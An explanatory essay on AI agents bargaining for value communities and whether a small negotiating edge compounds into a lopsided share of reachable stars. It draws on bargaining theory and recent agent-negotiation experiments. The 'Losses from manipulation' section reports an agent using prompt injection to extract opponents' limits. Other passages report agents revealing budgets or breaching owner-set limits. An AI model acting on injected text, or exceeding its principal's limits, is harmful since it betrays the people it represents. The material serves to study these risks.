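# Whether Small Bargaining Advantages Compound into Lopsided Shares of the Long-Term Future

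## What would be bargained over, and what counts as a small advantage?

Groups with different values may one day have to divide the energy and matter of other star systems, and they could do it by negotiating. AI agents would probably do most of the negotiating, but nobody knows how much the quality of those agents would matter. A group whose agents were slightly harder to manipulate than the others' might end up with slightly more than an equal share, or with nearly everything if each gain made the next one easier.

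According to the astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe*, radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10^21 stars (a 2 followed by 21 zeros), because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the rest out of reach. The Milky Way has about 200 billion stars, or one ten-billionth of that number. A *value community* is a group that shares an idea of what the future is for and bargains as one party. Its *delegate* is an AI agent that negotiates for it and can commit it to terms.

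### Why communities might bargain instead of fighting

The basic idea is moral trade, which Ord (2015) defines in *Moral Trade* as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities for the world's poorest people. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about a great deal, and both think the world is better for it. Even direct opponents can trade. Two colleagues who are about to give $1,000 each to charities on opposite sides of the gun debate can agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

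Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) applies this to the whole reachable universe. Suppose most people have fairly ordinary ideas of a good society, while a smaller group holds that the best future contains as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each side would get a future close to the best it can imagine, even though the majority has one galaxy and the minority has billions.

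The alternative to bargaining is to fight for everything. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, compares the two using invented factions with equal chances of winning total control. Deep ecologists want to keep ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end suffering in the wild. If victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat 0, fighting is worth 50 to each on average. But if they agreed that the welfarists would remove only the animals the ecologists care least about, both sides might value the result at 60. Each side gains the extra 10 because the factions have different priorities.

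Moorhouse and MacAskill think some reasons for trade might fade in a very advanced civilisation, because investors with superintelligent advisers would seldom disagree about what is going to happen. Other reasons should last. One community may want rocky planets that another doesn't care about, and communities can also differ in their preferences about near and distant resources, having things soon or late, and risk. Deals should also become easier to make, because delegates would have abundant time to look for good terms and contracts would be unbreakable. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats, because a community that can credibly commit to doing something another community finds terrible can extract concessions without offering anything in return.

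Usually several different agreements would leave both parties to a moral trade better off than no agreement. Ord observes that the choice among them depends on how the parties negotiate. A party with a better delegate could therefore get better terms.

### Walk-away value, surplus and the 52/48 split

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains the main quantities with the sale of a house. Aruna will sell for no less than £50,000, and Mohan will pay no more than £70,000. A party's *walk-away value* is what it gets if there is no agreement. The *surplus* is what an agreement adds to the sum of the parties' walk-away values, here £20,000, and a party's *surplus share* is the fraction of the surplus it gets. A price of £60,000 gives each party half, while £60,400 gives Aruna 52% and Mohan 48%.

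Suppose two communities, A and B, could each secure 40 units of resources without a deal. With a deal, they could use 100 units between them, because neither would have to spend resources guarding against the other. The surplus is 20. If A's delegate wins 52% of it, A ends with 50.4 units and B with 49.6. The gap in surplus shares is four percentage points, but the gap in *holdings*, meaning all the resources a community controls, is less than one. If neither side could secure anything without a deal, the whole 100 would be surplus, and A would hold 52 units and B 48. The effect of a 52/48 bargain on holdings therefore depends on how much each side could secure without a deal.

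Economists usually write such outcomes down with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Let d_A and d_B stand for the two walk-away values, x_A and x_B for what each side receives, and w for a number between 0 and 1 that serves as A's weight. The solution with unequal weights is the possible agreement that makes this product as large as it can be:

(x_A − d_A)^w × (x_B − d_B)^(1 − w)

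Each bracket is one party's gain over walking away. Nash's original version gives both parties the same weight because one of his axioms requires equal treatment of parties whose positions in the model are identical. Using unequal weights means dropping that axiom. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) states the definition for any number of parties.

In the simplest case, each community's weight equals its share of the surplus. Assume that B receives in full whatever A gives up, and that both communities have *linear values*, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much to them. If S is the surplus and g is A's gain, B gains S − g. Maximising the weighted product of these gains is the same as maximising its logarithm, w ln g + (1 − w) ln(S − g), where w is A's weight. The maximum lies where w/g = (1 − w)/(S − g), which gives g = wS. A 52/48 split therefore corresponds to weights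 of 0.52 and 0.48. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (Kryskowski and Kryskowski, 2020) reaches the same formula for patent disputes, in which each party gets its walk-away value back plus its weight times the surplus.

Shares stop matching bargaining weights when the parties cannot transfer value one for one. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists would win a fight with a probability of 80% and the welfarists with 20%. The weights are equal, but because the possible deals lie on a curve, the solution gives the welfarists a gain of about 14 points and the ecologists about 8. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) also points out that a suitable choice of weights can produce any efficient division, so a weight of 0.52 only records that A won 52% unless there is a separate account of where the weight comes from.

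### Where two extra points might come from

Several different things can raise a party's weight. Kryskowski and Kryskowski quote a textbook by Muthoo that lists the bargainers' tactics, the procedure, the information each side has and how heavily each discounts the future. None of these shows up in the walk-away values. To measure how much a less manipulable delegate is worth, one has to separate its effect from these other influences.

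A better walk-away value is the easiest advantage to separate, because it enters the formula on its own. Its effect depends on the kind of fallback. Muthoo argues that if Aruna has a standing offer of £59,000 from another buyer, Mohan can ignore it, because she would never take it over the £60,000 he is already offering. He would have to match an offer of £62,000. Fallbacks count in full when talks may collapse for reasons that neither party controls. In Muthoo's example, Aruna would make £3,000 after a collapse and Mohan £7,000, so only £10,000 is left to divide, and an equal split puts the price at £58,000. The Nash formula fits this second situation, which is probably closer to that of communities with no higher authority above them. A community that could seize more by force would get a better deal even if the delegates were identical. Extortion also works by changing a walk-away value,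 since a credible threat lowers what the victim can expect if it refuses.

Patience is a separate source of advantage. If Aruna can wait and Mohan is desperate for a house, the price may come close to £69,000, which gives her 95% of the surplus. The influence of patience can be very large when AI delegates do the bargaining. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, in which a buyer who privately knew the demand for a product haggled with a seller over quantity and payment. How patient each side was instructed to be accounted for 90% of the variation in surplus division that the experimental design produced. Liang and Xu also note that, with delegation, how much delay actually harms the owner is separate from how patient the owner tells the agent to act. An advantage that comes from one line of instructions is little evidence of whose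 agent is better.

Attitude to risk matters for similar reasons. Muthoo explains that the party that fears a breakdown more will settle for less. A community that needs only a modest, secure amount may often be that party.

The rest depends on the delegate itself, whose general negotiating skill is distinct from its manipulability. Skill includes working out what the other side wants, finding exchanges that enlarge the surplus, and judging when to concede. *Manipulability* is how far a counterparty can move a delegate to worse terms by means other than a better offer or true, relevant information. A delegate can be a skilled negotiator but easy to manipulate, or the reverse. In the bargaining experiments in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models worked out the other side's preferences accurately and early but did not reliably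 use that knowledge to get better deals. The final agreements followed the opening offers more closely than what the parties actually valued. An opponent who notices this can get better terms by opening with an extreme number.

A cleaner way to tell the two apart would be to hold the offers fixed and change only the words. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a simulated counterpart whose messages convey mood and pressure but never change the price it has committed to in that turn. In some versions the tone is an honest sign of a conciliatory or aggressive stance, and an agent that reads it well is showing skill. In others it is a poor guide, and an agent that concedes because of it gets nothing in exchange.

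The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Tomasik contrasts persuasion by evidence and argument with persuasion by deceptive images or smears, but concedes that the hearer decides which kind a given attempt is. A community that considers every attempt to change its mind underhanded would say its delegate had been manipulated whenever the delegate learned something unwelcome. Requiring the information to be true and relevant rules out most of these cases, though communities could still argue about relevance.

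A's *edge* is the part of its surplus share above an equal split that comes from having a delegate that is better or harder to manipulate. In the 52/48 example, the two communities have the same patience, the same attitude to risk and equally good fallbacks, so A's edge is two percentage points. That figure is an assumption chosen to be small, and experiments with current agents have found both smaller and larger gaps.

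### Winning less, and losing outright

A weak delegate can lose value for its community in two ways, and the second can lose more. Take again the case where B can secure 40 units by walking away and the surplus is 20. If B's delegate wins only part of the surplus, B gets less than it might have but still gains from the deal. Even if A takes the entire surplus, B keeps its 40. But if the delegate accepts less than the walk-away value, B can end up with far less than 40. The delegate could sign for 30 units, or for 4, when B would have done better to refuse.

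The Nash solution cannot describe a deal of that second sort because it assumes that nobody accepts less than the walk-away value, but real agents sometimes do. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle class and zero for the strongest. Zhang and colleagues score the two failures separately, measuring how much of the surplus an agent wins when a profitable deal exists and how often it signs anyway when none does.

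Stronger models seem to have largely stopped making this mistake in simple settings, where the instructions state the payoff formula and software could check each contract before anyone signs it. That improvement may not carry over to communities, because B's fallback might depend on how a conflict would go or on what lies in an unexplored galaxy. A counterparty could then distort the delegate's estimate of its own walk-away value instead of changing the offer, and a check that used the wrong estimate would approve a ruinous deal.

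### What a share of the stars is worth

Suppose B's share of the reachable stars falls from 48% to 4%, or from about 9.6 × 10^20 stars to 8 × 10^19. For a community with linear values, such as one that wants as many happy lives as possible and gets the same number from each star, this is a loss of about 92%.

Other communities would hardly notice the loss, because they have *satiable values*, which a small amount of resources nearly fulfils. Tomasik mentions the egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, perhaps with a few backups. For her, 4% of the stars is as good as all of them. An intermediate case is a community whose value grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The natural logarithm of B's holdings falls from about 48.3 to 45.8, a loss of roughly 5%. That percentage assumes value starts at one star. If it starts at one galaxy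 of 200 billion stars, the loss is about 11%.

| B's values | Value lost when B falls from 48% to 4% |
|---|---|
| Linear | about 92% |
| Logarithm of the number of stars | about 5% |
| Logarithm of the number of galaxies | about 11% |
| Fulfilled by a single galaxy | none |

How much a community gains from bargaining also depends on how the value it places on resources grows as it gets more of them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with two great powers that have equal chances of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let one party take control of nearly all resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If value is logarithmic, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, so an even division of 5,000 each is far better. If value is linear, the gamble is worth about 5,000 units,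 so the even division is no improvement unless the contest would destroy resources.

This is one reason why trade does least for linear values. Another, from Moorhouse and MacAskill, is that if each community's ideal use of matter is very specific, hardly any use will serve both. Two communities that each want temples everywhere, but to different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Another Forethought essay, *Moral public goods are a big deal*, gives an upper limit on the gain. Even if two linear communities that own a galaxy each found a hybrid society that was 99.999% ideal for both, each would only double what it had.

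The same essay describes an important exception. A million people might each have a galaxy and value copies of themselves a thousand times more than some good that they all value a little. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as one galaxy could produce and ends up a thousand times better off. That requires some common values and a way to stop people from benefiting from the shared good without contributing to it.

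Linear communities suffer most from a small share, and they may also come to control most resources, since Forethought expects people with satiable values to trade distant resources away to them. But when two linear communities already hold their resources securely, they have little surplus to bargain over. With walk-away values of 49.5 each out of 100, a 52/48 split of the remaining 1 leaves A with 50.02 and B with 49.98. A 52/48 edge is dangerous mainly where much of the total is still unassigned, or where a delegate can bargain away what its community already had.

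### A small gap, a growing gap and a single large one

An advantage of two percentage points could lead to three outcomes that discussions easily run together.

The mildest case is a small inequality that lasts. A wins 52% of each new batch of unclaimed resources and B wins 48%, until nothing is left to divide. The ratio of A's holdings to B's settles at about 1.08. The inequality may be permanent, and some people would consider it unfair, but B still gets nearly half of everything.

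In a growing inequality, the resources A has already won improve its results in the next round. A might use them to get a better delegate or a stronger fallback, so that its share rises from 52% to 54%, then 58%. A permanent two-point edge does not grow this way unless the gains from one bargain improve A's terms in the next. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) similarly distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing advantages when discussing leads in advanced AI.

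A large inequality can also appear all at once. B's delegate might sign an early agreement that gives A 96% of the stars, because it misjudged B's fallback or overlooked what a clause would come to mean. An early agreement could just as well protect B, if the parties fix nearly equal shares before anyone knows who will lead. In either case, later bargaining hardly matters because little remains to bargain over.

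If B ends with 4%, we can't tell from that figure alone whether it lost ground over a thousand bargains or lost nearly everything in one. We could tell from A's share of the surplus in each bargain. We could also use those shares to tell whether B could still have recovered by improving its delegate along the way.

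## How much do people lose today when their AI agent is the weaker one?

Several teams have studied bargaining between AI agents of unequal quality over used goods, job offers or supply contracts. The side with the weaker agent usually does worse, and it often loses more than A's edge over B, which is two percentage points of surplus. The loss varies greatly with the task, which side is selling and which company made the agents.

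### Worse prices for both buyers and sellers

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in real goods that the AI company ran among 69 employees of its San Francisco office. In December 2025, its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Each participant then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform, and nobody could step in once trading began.

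The agents did this in four separate markets at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Employees handed over only the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where 186 deals totaled just over $4,000. The other three markets were for comparison. Haiku was assigned at random, so whether someone got the weaker agent did not depend on what they had to sell.

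For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was $20.05, so a weaker agent cost its owner about 12 or 13% of the price. Opus users also closed about two more deals each than Haiku users. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. The average person in the real market made between five and six deals, so the worse prices alone would have cost a Haiku user about $14.

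These estimates cover only completed trades, and Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents, but these averages appear to cover different mixes of items. For the same item, the estimated gap is less than half as large.

Prices alone don't determine each side's share of the surplus. If the seller of a typical item would have accepted $10 and the buyer would have paid $30, the surplus was $20, and $2.68 was about 13% of it. For $2.68 to be only two percentage points of the surplus, the surplus would have had to be $134, more than any agent had to spend, so the gap between Opus and Haiku was almost certainly larger than A's edge over B.

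*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found losses of a similar order in an earlier experiment with imaginary money. Nine language models bargained over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses, each playing both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price. The buyer also knew its own budget, and the seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. To measure the cost of a weak agent, the paper compared prices in 39 cases where every pairing had reached a deal, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. When the other side was the strong model, weak buyers paid 1 to 2% more than a strong buyer did, and weak sellers got 7 to 14% less than a strong seller did, or about 9.5% less on average.

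Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe that 9.5% as lost earnings, but their table records the sale price without subtracting the seller's costs. If a house had cost the seller 70% of its usual price, selling it for 9.5% less would remove nearly a third of the profit. The mean price was about $1.4 million, so property sales must dominate these averages.

The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points against a GPT-3.5 seller. This may be because only the seller knew the wholesale cost and so had more information to use well or badly. In Project Deal, weak buyers and weak sellers lost about the same amount.

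Some weak agents also made deals their owners had forbidden. As buyers, GPT-3.5 exceeded its budget in about 6% of cases and the smallest Qwen model in about 12%. As sellers, they went below cost in about 6% and 8%. The DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini stayed under 3% and 1% respectively. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives an example from this work in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but the agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900.

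### How small a difference in skill gives a 52/48 split

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured surplus shares directly, using exercises adapted from business-school negotiation courses. In these exercises, each side knows what every possible contract is worth to it and what it gets by walking away. Before ranking any models, the study tested 232 of them on a land sale that could not succeed, because the buyer needed full freedom over the site and the seller would sell only if its current use continued. Each model played both sides six times, and 83 of the 232 failed to walk away every time. After further tests and filters, 13 models remained.

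Those 13 bargained with each other over a job offer, a licence for an invention and the price of a contractor's work. Each model met each opponent six times in each role. To turn the results into a ranking, Zhu, Cui and colleagues assumed that the shares follow this rule:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = (A's skill − B's skill) + role correction + first-speaker correction

Here s is the share of the surplus that A should win on average. The left side, the logit of s, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's, which is zero when the split is equal. The role correction accounts for exercises that favour one side regardless of who plays it, and the first-speaker correction accounts for any advantage or disadvantage from speaking first. Individual results vary around s, and the method also estimates by how much in each exercise.

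If both corrections are zero, a 52/48 split requires a skill gap of ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08. Only the difference in skill matters, so the split would stay at 52/48 if both communities improved their delegates by the same amount. Judging by the models' estimated skills without extra planning software, 0.08 is a small gap.

| Comparison | Skill gap | Expected split |
|---|---|---|
| Communities A and B | 0.08 | 52/48 |
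| GPT-5 and the runner-up, Grok-4.1-Fast, in all exercises | 0.09 | 52/48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 when the contract has several terms | 0.16 | 54/46 |
| GPT-5 and the last of the 13, ERNIE-4.5, in all exercises | 0.58 | 64/36 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 when only the price is open | 0.78 | 69/31 |

A's edge is therefore about as large as the gap between the best model and the second best. It is also close to the smallest gap this method can detect. The skill estimates are relative to one reference model, with a margin of error of about ±0.09, so a model that was really 0.08 better than the reference might be indistinguishable from it.

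Most of the 13 models never accepted a deal worse than walking away, and even ERNIE-4.5 did so in only 5% of its deals. But the selection had already removed the models most prone to that mistake, so other agents people use may make it more often.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues also had GPT-5 bargain with business students at the end of a negotiation course. The students had just received coaching for this kind of exercise, and GPT-5 had planning software to help it. GPT-5 clearly did better in 68 sessions over the price of a small property, taking 60.3% of the surplus to the students' 39.7%. It was always the buyer, so part of that gap may come from the role. In 40 sessions over a job offer with several terms, where roles were assigned at random, GPT-5 took 46.2% and the students 53.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

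### Why the losing side may not notice

After the trading in Project Deal, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets, without knowing which models had produced which results. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning that the deal favoured neither side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus outcome higher and 11 the Haiku outcome.

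Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. With only 28 people, the result is consistent with anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80% of people preferring Opus, so a larger survey might find that most people can tell. Still, many of the 28 preferred the result of the agent that had got worse prices, even though they could compare both results, which people whose agents bargain for them in ordinary life could not do.

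The *PieArena* estimates suggest that a small edge is hard to see because results vary widely from one negotiation to the next. When two equally skilled agents negotiate a price, one agent's share typically differs from 50% by about 14 percentage points. When they negotiate a job offer, it differs by about 28 points. To estimate an agent's average share to within two points, its owner would need about 190 price negotiations or about 730 job-offer negotiations. The employees in Project Deal had five or six deals per market to judge from.

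A community in B's position might therefore fall behind for a long time before it could tell from its own records that something was wrong. It could find out sooner by running thousands of practice bargains, if it had access to opponents similar to A's delegate.

### The better agent is not always the same one

In the table above, GPT-5 has a large advantage over Claude Opus 4.5 when only the price is negotiable and a moderate disadvantage when the contract has several terms. GPT-5 ranked first of 13 in the single-price exercise and Claude Opus 4.5 eleventh, but in the exercises with several terms Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first and GPT-5 fourth. An agreement about star systems would probably have many terms, so results from haggling over one price may not predict its outcome well.

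An agent's role, or whether it speaks first, can matter more than A's whole edge. In the contractor exercise, Zhu, Cui and colleagues estimate that one of the two roles would win about 62% of the surplus between equally skilled agents. Across all three exercises, an agent that spoke first could expect only about 47% against an equally skilled opponent. If B's agent always had to speak first, B could get less than 48% even with an agent as good as A's.

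That seems to conflict with Cosentino and colleagues' observation that opening offers influenced outcomes. Both findings could hold if many agents open too modestly, though neither team tested that explanation.

Better information doesn't always help an agent either. Cosentino and colleagues had copies of the same model negotiate a car sale with ten terms, and in one version they told only the seller what the buyer cared about. On a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the ideal contract, the buyer's average result rose by 0.07 and the seller's fell by 0.04. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return.

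Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiments produced a gap close to the size of A's edge. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer won 37.9% of the surplus and a buyer using the smaller GPT-5-mini won 35.2%. But when the agents came from different companies, a model's rank no longer reliably predicted its share. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model created value as well as other strong models did, yet it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' flagships. Google's Gemini won 67% as a buyer in such matchups and 48% as a seller.

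Some of this seems to come from habits that each company's models picked up in training. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers won an average of 70% of the surplus among Qwen models, 50% among Google's and 40% among OpenAI's. A Qwen seller may concede more for reasons that have little to do with its reasoning ability. This also counts against giving each model a single skill score, as the *PieArena* method does within each set of exercises. If the result depends on the opponent and the role, A's delegate might beat B's, and B's might beat C's, but A's might still lose to C's.

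The owner's instructions can also make results unequal, though the evidence is mixed. In Project Deal, some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and this had no clear effect on how much they sold or what they paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. By contrast, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model fixed and varied who wrote the instructions. Liang and Xu report that in that study, the differences between the writers carried over into the results and grew larger.

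*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bigger test of instructions. In this competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other 180,098 times over items such as a chair, a rental contract and a job. Agents told to be assertive won more of the surplus in the deals they made but failed to reach a deal more often. Agents told to be friendly and sympathetic got slightly worse terms per deal but did better overall because they reached many more deals. Anthropic may have found nothing similar because the trades of 69 people were too few to detect such effects.

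MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents walked away from one deliberately ruthless agent so often that it struggled to win much. Walking away protects the other side only if it has a tolerable alternative to a deal. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, suggested to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. A community with a weak fallback could be in that position.

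### Losses from manipulation

Most of these experiments compare agents that differ in general capability, so they don't measure how much B would lose if its delegate were as capable as A's but easier to manipulate.

The most direct example comes from the competition, where one of the agents that won the most surplus used prompt injection, which means putting text into a message that another AI system mistakes for an instruction. The attack led other agents to reveal what they would accept, and the attacker used this to press for better terms. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the attacker's counterparts rated the experience poorly enough to put it in the bottom 12% of agents. Its designer had combined the attack with an ordinary bargaining technique, so the result doesn't show how much the attack alone contributed. Curhan told Walsh that AI negotiators "can be exploited in ways humans cannot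 be exploited."

Less technical pressure, such as asking for a buyer's budget, can work too. In the consumer experiments of Zhu, Sun and colleagues, many buyer agents revealed their budgets when sellers asked, although they had been instructed not to unless necessary. Sellers then based their offers on those budgets. Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price, which both sides knew from the start. The DeepSeek models and OpenAI's newer models did not overpay in this way.

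Conversation can also shift the split. When Liang and Xu had two copies of GPT-5-mini bargain, the buyer won 51.3% of the surplus if they could exchange only numerical offers and 41.9% if they could talk. Some of that difference could come from honest conversation rather than manipulation, because the buyer knew something about demand that the seller did not. With Google's stronger models, talking shifted the split in the opposite direction, so it doesn't always favour the same side.

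Manipulation may also cause a different pattern of losses than a lack of skill does. An agent that haggles slightly worse loses a little in most bargains, while one manipulated into revealing its walk-away value can lose almost all of the surplus in a single bargain. In the house sale between Aruna and Mohan, if Mohan's agent revealed that he would pay up to £70,000, Aruna could hold out for nearly all of the £20,000 surplus.

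Suppose A's attacks on B's delegate fail in 96% of bargains, and the two communities then split the surplus equally. In the other 4%, A takes all of it. A's average share is 0.96 × 50% + 0.04 × 100% = 52%. Over a thousand small bargains of equal value, B would end up with about as much as if it had lost two percentage points every time. But in a single bargain over everything, B would have a 4% chance of getting only its walk-away value. The average share is therefore a poor guide to the danger in one very large agreement. Experimenters would have to report how often a delegate loses nearly the whole surplus, and why, before anyone could judge that danger.

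### Do the losses grow from one bargain to the next?

None of these experiments measures compounding. Anthropic asks whether better agents might reinforce or compound existing economic inequalities, but its experiment could not test this because every participant began with the same $100 and kept the same model until the end of each market. Nobody could use the proceeds of a good sale to get a better agent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues also suggest that access to stronger models could reinforce economic disparities, but the gap they found comes from separate sales, where doing well in one gave no advantage in the next.

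Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations. They leave to later research whether the benefits of warmth would compound as agents came to trust each other. That kind of compounding could counteract the kind that threatens B. If agents remembered how others had treated them, a delegate that took too much in the first bargain might get worse terms in the second.

The gaps could be larger or smaller with more at stake. The agents in these studies were trading used goods or imaginary houses, and Anthropic did not try to make its market especially adversarial. Communities dividing star systems would put far more effort into finding weaknesses in each other's delegates and fixing those in their own. The strongest models in these tests date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the outcome for A and B depends on how much their delegates differ, and that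 difference could persist even if both became very hard to fool.

A direct test of compounding would have the same parties bargain many times and let them spend their winnings on better agents or better fallback options. Experimenters would track each side's share of the surplus in every bargain and compare the results with a second group whose winnings had no effect on later bargains. If the leader's share rose only in the first group, that would be evidence of compounding.

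## When does a small advantage grow, and when does it stay small?

A constant 52/48 edge can leave A with 52% of everything or with more than 99%, depending on what each bargain divides and whether the division follows what the communities already own. The four cases below illustrate the difference but are not forecasts. Each has only two communities and keeps the edge the same forever, so B never catches up and A's delegate doesn't get better terms as A grows richer.

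### Spent gains and a fixed split

In the *spent gains* case, each bargain divides a new surplus and the communities use up whatever they win. If every surplus is 100 units, A wins 52 and B wins 48 each time. The gap between their total winnings grows from 4 units after one bargain to 4,000 after a thousand, but A's share of all the gains stays at 52% because nothing it wins affects the next bargain.

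Reinvestment might seem to be what turns a small edge into a large one, as it does with money that earns interest. It doesn't do so by itself. In the *fixed split* case, both communities add their winnings to their holdings, larger holdings produce a larger surplus, and the delegates still divide every surplus 52/48. Suppose the combined holdings grow from T₀ to T, and A's share at the start is a₀. A then has its original holdings plus 52% of the growth:

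A's share = [a₀T₀ + 0.52(T − T₀)] / T = 0.52 + (a₀ − 0.52) × T₀/T

Every doubling of the total halves the distance between A's share and 52%. If A starts with 50%, it has 51% after one doubling and 51.5% after two. If it starts with only 10%, it has 31% after one doubling and almost exactly 52% after ten. If it starts with 90%, it falls to 71% after one doubling and also approaches 52%. In this case growth removes earlier inequalities, and even a B that starts with very little would recover to nearly half.

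This happens because B's size doesn't affect the terms it gets. Suppose a treaty requires both communities to consent before anyone settles a new galaxy. B could block the settlement whether it held one star or half of all stars, so its consent might always be worth 48% of the surplus. If A could settle the galaxy alone, B's consent would be worth much less.

### A split that follows holdings

Partners in a joint venture often divide the proceeds according to what each put in. If two communities pool their ships to settle a region, the one that sent three quarters of the ships may expect about three quarters of the stars. In the *proportional split* case, the delegates start from that principle, but A's delegate gets slightly better terms, so each unit A contributes earns 52 for every 48 that a unit from B earns.

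Let a be A's share of the combined holdings T, and suppose T grows by a small amount dT. For the two gains to add up to dT, A's holdings must grow at the rate (0.52/m) × dT/T and B's at the rate (0.48/m) × dT/T, where m = 0.52a + 0.48(1 − a). The *odds of holdings* are A's holdings divided by B's, so 1 means an even division and 9 means that A has 90%. Subtracting B's growth rate from A's gives the growth rate of the odds:

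d ln(odds) / d ln T = 0.04 / m

When the communities are equal, m is 0.5 and the rate is 0.08. The rate falls only to 0.077 as A's share approaches 100%. The logarithm of A's odds rises by about 0.08 each time the total grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or by about 0.055 per doubling. A's share reaches 90% when the logarithm has risen from 0 to ln 9, or about 2.2, which takes about 40 doublings. Reaching 99% takes about 85. These figures assume many small bargains. If each doubling came from one big bargain, A would need about 55 doublings to reach 90%.

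B would see little wrong in any single year. If its holdings grew by 2% a year, A's would grow by about 2.17%. B gains from every deal its delegate signs, so it should not have refused any of them if the only alternative was no deal.

### Putting existing holdings back on the table

In the *rebargained holdings* case, the advantage compounds even if resources don't grow. The delegates repeatedly renegotiate who owns what already exists, and each bargain multiplies the odds by 52/48. If they start with equal holdings, the odds after n bargains are (52/48)^n, which passes 9 at the 28th bargain and 99 at the 58th. Two AI delegates might get through 58 bargains in an afternoon, whereas 85 doublings of physical resources would take far longer.

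But B's delegate would have to keep accepting deals worth less to B than walking away. If B's holdings are secure, it can walk away with everything it already owns. Since the total is fixed, A can gain only what B loses, and if both have linear values there is no surplus to divide. B would have done better to refuse even the first bargain, which takes it from 50 units to 48. B then loses up to 8% of what it has left in each later bargain, and is down to 9.6 units after 28 bargains and less than one after 58.

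B could sensibly sign in some situations. It might trade distant stars for something it values more, which would shrink its holdings but leave it better off by its own standards. It might also be unable to defend what it owns, so that walking away is worth less than its current holdings. Without some such reason, B would be making the mistake of accepting a deal worth less than walking away. The strongest models in Liang and Xu's experiments never made that mistake, though they knew exactly what walking away was worth.

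| Illustration | What the delegates divide | A's share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Spent gains | a new surplus, which is then used up | 52% of all gains |
| Fixed split | a new surplus, which is then reinvested | tends to 52% of holdings |
| Proportional split | a new surplus, in proportion to holdings but tilted towards A | 90% after about 40 doublings, 99% after about 85 |
| Rebargained holdings | everything the communities already own | 90% after 28 bargains, 99% after 58 |

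### How many doublings are left

The proportional split is dangerous only if enough growth remains. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives humanity's present energy use as about 12 trillion watts, the Sun's output as 4 × 10^26 watts, and the power available to a civilisation that reached every galaxy it could ever affect as about 4 × 10^46 watts. The last figure is about 3 × 10^33 times the first, which leaves room for 111 doublings.

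| Energy available | Watts | Doublings from today | A's share under the proportional split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human use today | 1.2 × 10^13 | 0 | 50% |
| All of the Sun's output | 4 × 10^26 | 45 | 92% |
| All starlight in the Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 81 | 98.8% |
| All starlight that can be reached | 4 × 10^46 | 111 | 99.7% |

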